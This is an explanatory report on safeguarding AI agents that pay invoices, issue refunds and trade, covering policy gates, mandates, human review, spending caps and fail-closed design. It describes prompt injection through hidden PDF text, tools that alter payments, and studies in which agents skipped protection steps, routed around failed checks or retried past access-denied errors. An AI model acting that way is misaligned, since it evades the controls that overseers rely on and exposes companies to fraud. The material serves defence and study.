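A model can't follow a rule that is missing from its context. The context holds a limited amount of text, so during long tasks the agent's software drops or summarizes the older parts. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes three ways this can make a rule fail: the software can drop the rule, weaken it in a summary, or keep its wording while what it refers to changes. For example, a summary might turn "Pay a changed account only after phoning the supplier" into "confirm changed accounts where appropriate". A rule about "this supplier" might survive word for word but refer to a different supplier once the conversation has moved on.

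Santos-Grueiro measured this by replaying recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, with a rule placed either in the protected system instructions or in an early message about the task. The replays varied the pressure, defined as the amount of competing text divided by the room available for it. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule survived intact.

| Framework and handling of old text | Place of the rule | Pressure 0.5 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 |
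|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, fixed token limit | System instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, fixed token limit | Early message | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the start and end | Early message | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | System instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | Early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summaries | Early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |

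These figures describe what happens under pressure, not how often it occurs. In the original recordings, pressure never exceeded 0.113, so none of those tasks would have lost a rule for lack of room. The one test of whether losing a rule leads to bad behaviour covered 90 runs across five models. The rule was missing or damaged in 20 of them, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any of the 90, possibly because the tools' descriptions hinted at the rules in every run. The study shows that a company can't assume a rule is still in the model's context just because someone once typed it in, but it doesn't show that agents misbehave when their rules disappear.

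Before each call to the model, the software should check that all the applicable rules fit in the model's input, and stop if they don't. In 48 test cases, many of which had more rules than would fit, software that repeated the applicable rules as best it could without this check continued with an incomplete set 25 times. With the check added, it stopped in those 25 cases and never continued with rules missing. Giving the software more room without adding the check still left 20 cases with incomplete rules.

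The gate's rules are stored outside the agent's context, so they still apply even if the context no longer includes them. It makes sense to put them in the agent's prompt too, because the agent should then propose fewer payments that the gate will refuse.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared adding safety instructions to the prompt with checking each tool call before it ran, using 580 scenarios, 99 of them financial. The instructions changed the scores of three strong models by between −0.3 and +0.4 points, while the checks raised the scores of all six models tested by 2.8 to 7.7 points. With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and 2 of 429 successful ones into failures. Another language model did the checking, so the result supports checking tool calls but is little evidence on whether code checks better than a model. Most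 of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

### What a gate cannot judge

A gate can check only what can be determined from the request and the records. Suppose a cardboard supplier delivers 380 boxes but knowingly bills for 400, and the warehouse signs for 400 without counting. The gate would approve the payment because the order, delivery note and invoice all match. It would also approve an invoice from a company owned by the purchasing manager's cousin if the manager had ordered real boxes at twice the market price, since those records would match too.

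The gate also relies on the supplier file being accurate. If a criminal has already persuaded someone to change a supplier's account number in that file, the payee check will find a match because both account numbers are the criminal's.

Some rules can't be written as a comparison. For example, "Pay reasonable legal expenses" requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Reddy and colleagues exclude rules like this from their method, along with any that need legal interpretation.

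A refusal also doesn't complete the task. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly refused the agent's actions, and the agent failed all five runs because it didn't find an allowed alternative. In the invoice system, it would be sensible to stop the agent after two refusals for the same order and pass the invoice to a person.

### Tying a payment to what the user authorised

The gate approves a payment, but something could still alter it on the way to the bank. Mao and colleagues list this among their attacks on financial agents. The agent reasons correctly, and then a compromised tool changes the details of the transaction. A signed payment mandate protects against this by carrying proof of what the user authorised all the way to whoever executes the payment. In outline:

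1. The manager's software writes a record of the payee's account, the amount, the order number, an expiry time and a number for one-time use.
2. The manager signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single digit of the record makes the check fail.
3. The payment agent submits the payment order with the mandate attached.
4. The bank or payment service checks the signature, compares the order with the mandate, and refuses if they differ or if the mandate has already served for another payment.

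If a tool replaces the cardboard supplier's account with another in the order, the order no longer matches the mandate. If the tool also changes the mandate, the signature check fails.

Several new payment protocols for agents use parts of this idea. Mao and colleagues compare them and describe their state in early 2026:

| Protocol | How it ties a payment to permission | State in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
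| AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) | States the intended payment first, so that a verifier can compare it with the actual one | No widely adopted implementation |
| MPP (Machine Payments Protocol) | Can tie the payment credential to a fingerprint of the exact request | Live on the Tempo blockchain; the most mature of the five |
| x402 | Authorises each paid web request separately | Early use by Coinbase; not yet a standard |
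| ERC-8004 | Enforces spending limits in code on the Ethereum blockchain | Draft with limited use |
| OKX APP | A broker checks the buyer's credential against a stored payment request | New; escrow and dispute handling still to come |

These protocols differ in what they protect. A spending limit above £18,400 would still let a tool redirect that amount to a criminal. A fingerprint of the request would catch the change, but wouldn't show that the original request was a bad idea. AP2's comparison comes closest to a mandate, because it starts from what somebody meant to pay.

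None of the five protocols protects the agent itself. If white text in a PDF leads the planning agent to put the wrong account in the record, and the manager signs it, the mandate makes the fraudulent payment look properly authorised. Mao and colleagues also find that the protocols' records fall short of what financial regulation requires, and that none of the protocols deals with manipulation that builds up over many individually valid payments.

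For an accounts department, the main practical gap is that this work centres on blockchains and paid web services, while suppliers mostly want bank transfers. A mandate is of little use if the bank doesn't check it. Until banks do, the company can have the gate check the mandate and send the order to the bank through its own code, with no outside tool in between. This doesn't protect against a compromise of the gate itself.

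A manager also can't read and sign 4,000 mandates a day. One mandate could cover "approved suppliers, up to £50,000 each, today only", but the agents would then choose the supplier and amount. The broader the mandate, the more the company relies on the gate. Individual mandates make most sense for payments that a person will review anyway.

### Which payments go to a person

Regulators have been moving towards selective review. Two Reuters stories, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) and an earlier one, together report that the Financial Stability Board published draft guidance in June 2026 calling for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. In the final version, from 15 October, the Board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The Board also dropped a suggestion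 that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like people.

What human review can achieve may be limited. *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, in The Asian Banker, reports that the limits of review at scale shaped the June draft. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a person in the loop. The two aims are compatible. The firm answers for every payment, reviewed or not, and should use its reviewers' time where a person can find something that the code can't.

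If 5% of the 4,000 daily payments go to a person, that makes 200 reviews. At three minutes each, they take 10 hours a day, or five hours each for two people. The triggers might divide them like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Trigger | Reviews a day |
|---|---|
| First payment to a new or changed account | 50 |
| Payment over £50,000 | 70 |
| Gate has refused the same order twice | 50 |
| Random sample of all other payments | 30 |

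Payments to new accounts and those over £50,000 are on the list because they are in tier 4. Changes to suppliers' bank details are in addition to these. Each change needs more than three minutes, because somebody should phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the change was requested. Fifteen such calls at 15 minutes each would add 3 hours and 45 minutes.

Only the random sample can reveal bad payments that the triggers miss, so it is worth keeping even though it looks like the obvious thing to cut. Reviewing 30 payments a day gives a sample of 600 in 20 working days. If reviewers find nothing wrong in those 600, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the unreviewed payments are bad, provided the reviewers would have recognized a bad one. This bound is loose, since 0.5% of the 3,830 daily payments in this group is still about 19 a day, but the sample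 would at least expose a common failure.

### Warnings that people click through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without checking it properly. This set-up encourages it. If 1% of the 200 reviewed payments are bad, reviewers will see 99 good ones for every bad one, so approving will nearly always be right. The coding-agent users who approved nearly every permission request fit this pattern, though most of those requests may have deserved approval.

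An error at Citigroup shows how badly a review screen can fail. No AI agent was involved, but a firm would put the same kind of controls around one. On 2 May 2022, a trader at the bank's London-based trading business meant to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, creating a basket worth US$444 billion.

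The order system responded with 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's companion *Final Notice* (2024) explains that a trader could override soft blocks but not hard ones. Only 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A second window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

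Later controls stopped or suspended most of the rest, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. Several European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

The trader did check the value. One field on the screen was supposed to multiply the number of units by the previous day's price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. The soft block on the basket's total value had also lost its data, and its warning didn't include an amount.

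The same soft block had a low enough threshold. It triggered at $100 million, and the basket was 4,440 times larger. But the London desk had no hard block on the total. The bank's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. That is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a block at that limit would rarely have stopped a legitimate order, but it would have cancelled the whole basket.

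The invoice system can use both kinds of limit. The gate holds payments above £50,000 for a person to review. It refuses payments above, say, £2 million, and no reviewer can approve them from the normal screen. The agents must not be able to bypass either limit. If the payment tool has an "override" setting, an agent that receives a warning may try again with it switched on, so the override needs a credential that no agent holds.

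Hard limits also need an owner and a review date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, staff raised that threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new figure until after the error two years later. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

### What the reviewer has to see

The Citigroup windows buried the one number that mattered, or got it wrong. A reviewer of the £18,400 payment needs a screen with little on it, and the gate should fill it in from the company's records:

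- The exact order that will go to the bank, with the payee, account and amount.
- The reason the payment needs review, such as "first payment to this account".
- The account on file, when it last changed and who changed it.
- The usual range of payments to this supplier.
- The original invoice, with any hidden text made visible.

If a value is missing, the screen should flag it and block approval until someone finds it. The planning agent's explanation is better hidden until the reviewer has made a first judgement, because it is fluent, usually supports paying, and may repeat the attacker's argument if the invoice contains an injected instruction.

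Reviewers need to decide on each payment separately, without a button that approves the whole queue, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. The company can also add a few fake payments that should be refused to the queue each week, with the bank connection disabled for them, and count how many the reviewers catch. This gives reviewers a reason to keep looking and measures how attentive they are.

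An approval should cover only the order that the reviewer saw. The gate can store a fingerprint of that order with the approval and check it against the current order before paying. If the planning agent corrects the amount from £18,400 to £18,450 after the approval, the fingerprints differ, and the payment goes back into the queue.

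## Limiting how much the agents can do

Payments that each pass the policy gate can still add up to a loss the company can't afford. Suppose the payment agent also refunds customers who report faulty goods. The gate can check that a customer bought the goods and that the refund doesn't exceed the price, but not whether the goods were faulty. If a criminal with a few hundred customer accounts finds wording that persuades the agents, every refund will pass. An execution limit would cap how much money goes out before somebody notices the fraud.

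### What to limit and where

Each kind of limit belongs in the part of the system that can count the thing being limited. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Limit | Example | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | £5,000 per refund | Policy gate |
| Cumulative amount | £100,000 of refunds in any 24 hours | Policy gate, with one counter for all agents |
| Rate | 20 refunds a minute | Policy gate |
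| Records read | 20 a day for suppliers with no open invoice | Database |
| Steps and retries | 30 tool calls per invoice, 3 attempts per call | Software that runs the agent's loop |
| Computing cost | £600 a day | Gateway that carries all calls to the model |
| Running time | 10 minutes per invoice | Platform that runs the agents |
| Code that agents write | 30 seconds, no network, no credentials | Sandbox |

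Telling agents how much of their budget remains, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) does, helps them plan. But code outside the model still has to enforce the limits, as it does the gate's other rules.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested such an outside check on payments. In a public contest, people tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into paying recipients that its policy forbade. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models. At the three policy levels with a list of permitted recipients, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs. When ordinary code checked each transfer first, they made none in 69,297 runs. Uchibeke's company makes the check, and the test measured who received the money, not whether the caps held. At one level, 79.4% of runs led to a payment request, and nearly all the payments went to the approved recipient. Caps matter because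 a list of permitted recipients does not limit those payments.

The effect of the limit on records depends on what it counts. The company handles 4,000 invoices a day from 3,000 suppliers, so a cap of 5,000 reads a day would allow normal work but would also let an agent copy the whole supplier file. Normal work should involve almost no reads of suppliers with no open invoice, so a low cap on those reads would rarely interfere with it.

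A step limit stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it is a poor substitute for a spending limit. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 incidents in which agents overspent on model calls. Retry loops were the most common pattern in the wider catalogue of 110 cases. Khan then reproduced one such loop with a cap of two cents. Three popular frameworks that count steps or turns exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, because a step can cost almost any amount. Two tools that track cost also exceeded it every time, because they check only after each call. Khan's own software, which sets aside a cautious estimate of the cost before each call, never exceeded the cap. The repeated runs were almost identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

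Cost is harder to cap exactly than steps or time because the provider bills for the length of the model's output, which nobody knows until the call ends. Before each call, *MeterRouter* (2026) takes the remaining budget, sets aside the minimum that later agents will need, and converts the rest into a maximum output length. As Khan warns, this works less well for reasoning models because their providers also charge for hidden text that the maximum may not cover.

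The worst incident in Khan's catalogue cost about $2,150, much less than one bad payment to a large supplier. Computing limits still matter because a runaway agent can use up the budget that other agents need. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway where spending rules are on by default, since a cap that someone forgot to enable fails without warning.

Code that agents write should run in a sandbox because it could otherwise get around every other limit. If the records agent writes a script to read an odd spreadsheet, and the script can reach the bank credential, the script can pay people without going through the gate. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) audited seven trading-agent programs and found that two run model-written code directly on the operator's machine. In one of the two, the model that writes the code also reads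 news and social media, so an attacker could plant a headline that leads to their own code running on that machine. The sandbox for the spreadsheet script should contain only the spreadsheet, and the platform should delete the sandbox afterwards.

### The most the company can lose

Suppose the gate allows at most r refunds a minute of at most a pounds each, and the company needs t minutes to detect a problem and stop the refunds. At most r × a × t pounds can go out in that time. If a cumulative cap C also applies, the refunds stop when they reach it, so the loss L has two upper bounds and the smaller one counts:

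L ≤ min(C, r × a × t)

At 20 refunds a minute of up to £5,000 each, and six minutes to stop, the exposure is 20 × £5,000 × 6 = £600,000. A shared cap of £100,000 reduces it to £100,000, which the agents would reach after one minute at full speed. The company can also change the other limits:

| Change | Rate × amount × time | Bound with the £100,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | £600,000 | £100,000 |
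| Slow refunds to 4 a minute | £120,000 | £100,000 |
| Stop within 1 minute | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Limit each refund to £500 | £60,000 | £60,000 |

If most refunds are small, the last change is probably the easiest, and a person would approve the larger ones. Cutting the response time to one minute would be much harder because somebody would have to be watching all the time.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies the same arithmetic to stock trading. In its example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the fault for two minutes, the program enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

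The time in the formula runs from the first bad payment, not from the alarm. A thief who takes £1,000 each working day stays far below every limit and has £100,000 after 100 days. The cap limits each day's loss, but only detection, such as the random sample of payments that people review, can end a slow theft.

The cap also has to apply to the total refunded over the previous 24 hours. If it reset at midnight instead, an attacker who started at 23:59 could take £100,000 before the reset and another £100,000 in the minute after it.

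### Why a limit for each agent is not enough

To handle more refunds, the company might run five copies of the payment agent and allow each £50,000 a day. Together they could pay out £250,000 a day without any exceeding its limit. An attacker can also split a £60,000 refund into twelve of £5,000. Adding up payments by recipient catches this if all twelve go to one account, but not if they go to twelve accounts. A cap on the total paid by all the copies works in both cases.

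An agent that can start other agents could exceed its resource limit if each new agent gets a fresh allowance. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, prevents this by counting each use of a resource against the limits of the agent that used it and every agent above it in the chain.

A shared cap needs a counter that all five agents use, but a simple counter can let them exceed the cap when two agents read it at the same time. Suppose the agents have refunded £96,000 and two of them each want to send £4,000. Both read the counter, find that £4,000 remains, and pay, which brings the total to £104,000. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which step happens first. With 20 such refunds in progress at once, the total could reach £176,000. The gate's existing lock doesn't prevent this because it makes requests wait for each other only when they are for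 the same order.

The gate therefore has to reserve the money before it pays, and only one request at a time may make a reservation:

```
function reserve(amount):
    lock(counter)                  # shared by all agents
    total = counter.paid_last_24h + counter.reserved
    allowed = (total + amount <= 100000)
    if allowed:
        counter.reserved += amount
    unlock(counter)
    return allowed
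```

If the bank accepts the refund, the gate moves the amount from "reserved" to "paid". If the bank definitely rejects it, the gate releases the reservation. If the connection drops, the amount stays reserved until somebody finds out whether the refund went through. *Agent libOS* handles unclear outcomes similarly, by counting the full reservation as used when it has no better measurement.

Khan tested this race with three agents making model calls from one budget of 60 units. Each call cost 23 units, so all three cost 69. The agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock, but never with a lock and reservations. However, the software reserved 31 units for each call, so it let only one agent run when the budget could have covered two. Such waste is a drawback when the cost is uncertain, and Khan's default estimator usually reserved several times the actual cost. This hardly applies to refunds,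 because the exact amount is known in advance.

Dividing the cap into fixed shares avoids the need for the counter. The SEC allows brokers to do this. A broker with a $1 million limit for a customer who trades at five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but can't raise the limit at one exchange because the customer has traded little at the others. For the refunds, each of the five agents would get £20,000. But one agent may run out while the other four have money left. When Khan divided the 60 units equally among the three agents, none could run, because each got 20 and a call required 31.

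With a shared counter, one compromised agent can use up the whole cap and leave genuine customers without refunds. A sensible compromise is a shared cap of £100,000 with a limit of £50,000 for each agent.

### One headline and 400 trading agents

Agents that each trade only their own small account can also do harm together. Wang and Saxena studied this with FARSIGHT, their framework for rating how well trading agents withstand market shocks and attacks. They applied it to 15 published designs, many of which divide the work among analyst, risk and trader agents.

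None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. None requires an agent both to record where news came from and to confirm it with another source. The papers received no credit on 39 of the 60 robustness ratings and full credit on none. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest set-up, so a risk agent that has to reason before acting could miss most of a crash. These ratings cover only what the papers describe, and a running system may have controls that its paper leaves out.

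Wang and Saxena audited the code of the seven designs that had released it. None of the seven programs enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells once losses reach a set level) outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes in its report. In FinAgent, it is in a strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's release lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. A language model did much of the audit after seeing the papers' ratings, which may have influenced it, but a conventional search of the code also covered risk limits. None of the programs can place a real order, so the missing limits become dangerous when somebody connects one to a broker.

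To estimate the danger, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 300 shares each in 108 market situations, and ran each situation three times per model. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. Luna sold in 77% of those cases, and the other two models sold in all of them. They nearly always sold all their shares.

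They then simulated an hour of trading in one stock with a fair value of $100. Up to 800 agents followed the measured behaviour, each making a decision once every four minutes. Ordinary traders bought whenever the price fell below the fair value. The fake report appeared after ten minutes. By itself, it lowered the price by only 0.1%. The price crashed by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 400 agents, it crashed in every run, whichever model they used. Each agent sold only its own 300 shares, but all the sales arrived within four minutes, faster than the ordinary traders could absorb them.

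The simulation also included two shocks without an attacker: a large seller and a crash about the size of the one in US shares in May 2010. The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake headline | Large seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
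| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Both, and a second source for news | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. They worked well against falling prices but less well against the headline, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The market still crashed in 6% of headline runs. The automatic halt, which did not call a model, froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. It stopped most of the sales the headline set off.

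A limit should stop an agent rather than make it do something else. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of forced sales pushed more agents past their limits, and those agents sold too. Refunds have no market price to set off such a cascade, but the advice still makes sense. If the company's refund limit tried to claw back the last hour's refunds, it would create new transactions while something was already wrong.

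The number of agents needed to crash a real market is much less certain. The simulated stock was thinly traded, and a market ten times deeper needed roughly ten times as many agents. When agents decided at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 did in 97%. The agents were also simplified versions of the published designs, and the halt and loss limits applied to all of them at once, while real brokers would adopt such controls unevenly. But combining a halt with hard limits remained effective in all 15 market variations Wang and Saxena tried, so the case for these controls depends less on the exact numbers.

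### What US brokers already have to do

Limits of this kind have been compulsory for conventional trading programs for years. SEC Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule, has applied since July 2011 to brokers that trade securities directly on an exchange or similar venue. It requires automatic checks before an order reaches the market, and most have a close equivalent in the refund system:

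| The rule | The refund system |
|---|---|
| Reject orders above a total credit limit for each customer, or a capital limit for the broker's own trading | Shared £100,000 cap |
| Reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period | £5,000 limit and rate limit |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Check for an earlier refund on the same purchase |
| Count orders when they enter the market, not when they execute | Reserve the amount before contacting the bank |
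| Keep the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | No agent or customer can change a limit |
| Review the controls at least once a year, with the chief executive certifying them | Named owner and annual review |

Some firms asked the SEC to count only executed orders, since many trading strategies cancel most of the orders they enter. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before anything executes. It does let brokers discount orders that are unlikely to execute, if they keep checking that their estimates are accurate. The refund system doesn't need this discount, because the bank carries out nearly every order it receives.

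The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that the rule covers all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them. Although the rule doesn't mention AI agents, a covered broker that let an agent trade shares would therefore need the same controls. The staff also require brokers that use separate control systems to coordinate them, a problem similar to the one with the five agents.

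Firms don't always have the limits that the law requires. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists failures to set order limits and capital thresholds among its examiners' findings. The rule itself doesn't apply to a company that is only paying its suppliers and customers, so such a company has to choose its own limits.

### Setting the thresholds

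Mao and colleagues write that loose spending limits allow large unauthorized payments, while tight ones get in the way of legitimate work. The SEC's staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits the exposure, and how the broker checks that it still fits. They give no formula for choosing the number.

For the refund cap, the company can start with last year's records and count the days on which genuine refunds would have reached each possible cap. Suppose that every such day costs £500 in staff time and complaints. A lower cap is worth having if the money it could save, multiplied by the chance of needing it, is greater than the cost of the extra stoppages. This gives a break-even probability:

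p = (extra stopped days a year × cost per day) ÷ (reduction in the largest possible loss)

| Daily cap | Days stopped last year | Break-even chance of a full loss, compared with the next cap down the table |
|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | 25 | 50% |
| £80,000 | 5 | 10% |
| £100,000 | 1 | 0.5% |
| £200,000 | 0 | |

In this invented example, lowering the cap from £200,000 to £100,000 adds one stoppage a year, at a cost of £500, and reduces the possible loss by £100,000. It pays off if the chance of an incident that would use up the whole cap is above 0.5% a year. Lowering the cap further to £60,000 makes sense only for a company that expects such an incident about every other year. The probability is always a guess, but the calculation shows how confident the company would have to be in its guess.

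A single cap on everything the system pays would be much less useful than narrower caps, such as one on the total paid to accounts less than a month old. If the average invoice is £2,000, the company pays suppliers £8 million a day, and any cap that allowed this would also allow a very large fraud. Rule 15c3-5 similarly requires brokers to set finer limits by sector or security where appropriate.

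The 300-share cap in Wang and Saxena's simulation was tighter than it needed to be. It equalled what each agent already held, so it blocked every purchase. With the cap and the automatic halt in place, 400 Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings in a calm hour, down from 9.8% without controls. Raising the cap to 600 shares brought trading back to 9.8% and changed the price falls under the hard limits by at most 0.1 percentage points. The halt also interrupted calm trading, stopping the Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour, which a less sensitive setting reduced to 1.5. A company can check whether its own limits are too strict by running last year's payments through them before switching them on.

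If the company lets a limit adjust itself, for example to twice the average of the past week, it should add a fixed ceiling that only a person can change. Otherwise, an attacker could raise the refund limit by increasing the fraudulent refunds a little each day. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks also has a moving threshold, based on the average price of the last five minutes. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the fake headline never triggered the pause in 300 runs, because the average fell along with the price.

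The company also needs a way to handle a surge in valid refund claims. A product recall could bring in £150,000 of them in a day, when customers are likely to be least patient with delays. The SEC suggests early warnings as a limit approaches. A message at £80,000 would give a manager time to review the refunds and decide whether to raise the cap for the rest of the day.

When an agent needs to make a single payment above its limit, it is better to approve that payment as an exception than to raise the limit. In an example in *Provable Authority* (2026), a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month proposes paying a new supplier $50,000. Two people approve that exact payment and the system reserves the money for it, but the agent's limits stay the same.

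## What the system should do when a control fails

The gate can enforce the £100,000 cap on refunds only while it can read the shared counter. If the counter's database crashes, the gate can fail closed and refuse every refund until the database is back, which keeps customers waiting, or it can fail open and pay refunds without counting them, which removes the cap.

Some products fail open unless the buyer changes a setting. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy gate called Oathpost. By default, if the gate doesn't respond, the agent's call runs anyway and the software records this with a marker. For roles not set to fail closed, the gate also treats unavailable counters as zero, which would give the refund agents a fresh £100,000 during an outage. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) advises operators to set every role that enforces a policy to fail closed,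 and to check the count of calls that ran without a decision.

### What failing closed costs

Let d be the cost of delaying a payment, q the chance that the missing control would have stopped it, and L the loss if a bad payment goes out. Failing closed is cheaper when

q × L > d

If delaying the £18,400 payment to the cardboard supplier costs £5 in staff time and goodwill, failing closed is cheaper as long as more than about one in 3,700 such payments is bad. The company can't estimate that proportion from its past records, because an attacker who can cause an outage will save forged invoices for the outage.

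Each control that fails closed also adds downtime. Suppose a payment needs five controls, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others. All five are up 0.999⁵ = 99.5% of the time, so payments stop for about seven minutes a day, compared with 1.4 minutes for a single control. That would delay about 20 of the company's 4,000 daily payments, and most could still go out the same day. But outages aren't spread evenly, and the same downtime could come as one 3.6-hour outage a month, which would hold up 1,800 payments if it fell in working hours.

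A second copy of each control would cut the blocked time to under half a second a day if the copies also failed independently, but they rarely do, because the same faulty update can disable both.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) considers failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the checks. It recommends redundancy, health monitoring, and timeouts that block the action. Without a timeout, a control that hangs never reports a failure. But timeouts have a weakness when the control is a language model. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can overload the model, so failing closed can turn an attack into an outage and failing open can let unsafe actions through.

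A control failure also causes more disruption when more of the work goes through that control. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a model checks every tool call, and if that model is unavailable, the system denies every agent's calls until the model recovers. The invoice system should not require a model-based check for payments that ordinary code can check.

### Agents look for another route

When a conventional program gets an error, it stops or runs whatever fallback its programmer wrote. An agent's loop adds the error to the model's input, and the model chooses the next step, which may be calling a different tool.

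When a call fails, the agent often tries again. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that agents treated failures as temporary and retried with small variations instead of working out whether the fault would last. In two of its case studies, agents kept retrying after "access denied" errors until they ran out of turns. Retrying wastes money, but it is safer than finding a way around the check.

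Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how often agents work around a failed control. They gave agents tasks that each included a protection step, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a report before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. They made some of these steps fail. The agents received no instruction to skip a step. Seven models each did 12 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 756 runs. The researchers judged the outcomes from the files, uploads and queries, not from what the agents reported.

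| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Acted without the protection | Dropped it after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injected faults | 251 | 33.5% | |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults aimed at the protection step | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

In a third of the runs, agents skipped the protection when nothing was broken, so keeping services running would not have solved the problem. Targeted faults made the problem considerably worse. In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped the protection after a failure, the agent still finished the task, so checking only whether the invoices were paid would not have revealed that the protection was missing.

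Results varied widely between models around this average. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped it after a failure, but only because it usually acted without protection from the start (25 of 36 runs). Qwen Plus lost the protection 58.3 percentage points more often with targeted faults than without faults.

Clearer error messages hardly helped. In a second experiment with four models and 1,296 runs, agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the message said the step had failed, and in 48 of 142 when it said the result was unknown. In 68 runs, agents continued towards the unprotected action even after a tool had verified signed evidence that the protection was missing.

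In the invoice system, an agent could try to get around a failed control by asking another agent. If the supplier file is down, the planning agent might ask the intake agent whether the new bank details are genuine. The intake agent can check only the PDF, which contains the white text "verified".

### Keeping the requirement when the route changes

Ma and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, attaches each protection to the action that needs it, whichever tools the agent uses to get there. It has three parts:

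1. A list that people write in advance states what must be true before each sensitive action. For a payment, the payee's account must match the supplier file. If the lookup fails, the requirement remains, and no new plan can remove it. Evidence counts only for the exact item it covers, so a scan of yesterday's version of a file doesn't cover today's.
2. A validator tries out the agent's alternative plan on copies of the data. It accepts a plan that copies a file before editing it and rejects one that makes the copy afterwards.
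3. An enforcement layer checks the requirements again just before each real action.

The third part does the same job as the gate in the invoice system. To see what the other parts add, Ma and colleagues ran four models through the 12 tasks, with and without faults, in three set-ups that gave the agents the same tools. The first had no defence. The second blocked unprotected actions and returned a generic refusal. The third also told the agent which requirement it hadn't met and guided it towards permitted alternatives.

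Of the 864 runs, 97 lost a protection, but none of the 576 defended runs did, as expected with a working gate. It is more useful to compare how many tasks the agents still finished when the protection service failed on its first three calls. GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with the guidance, although the margin of error for that gain reaches zero. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 tasks to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly everything with blocking alone, so it had little to gain.

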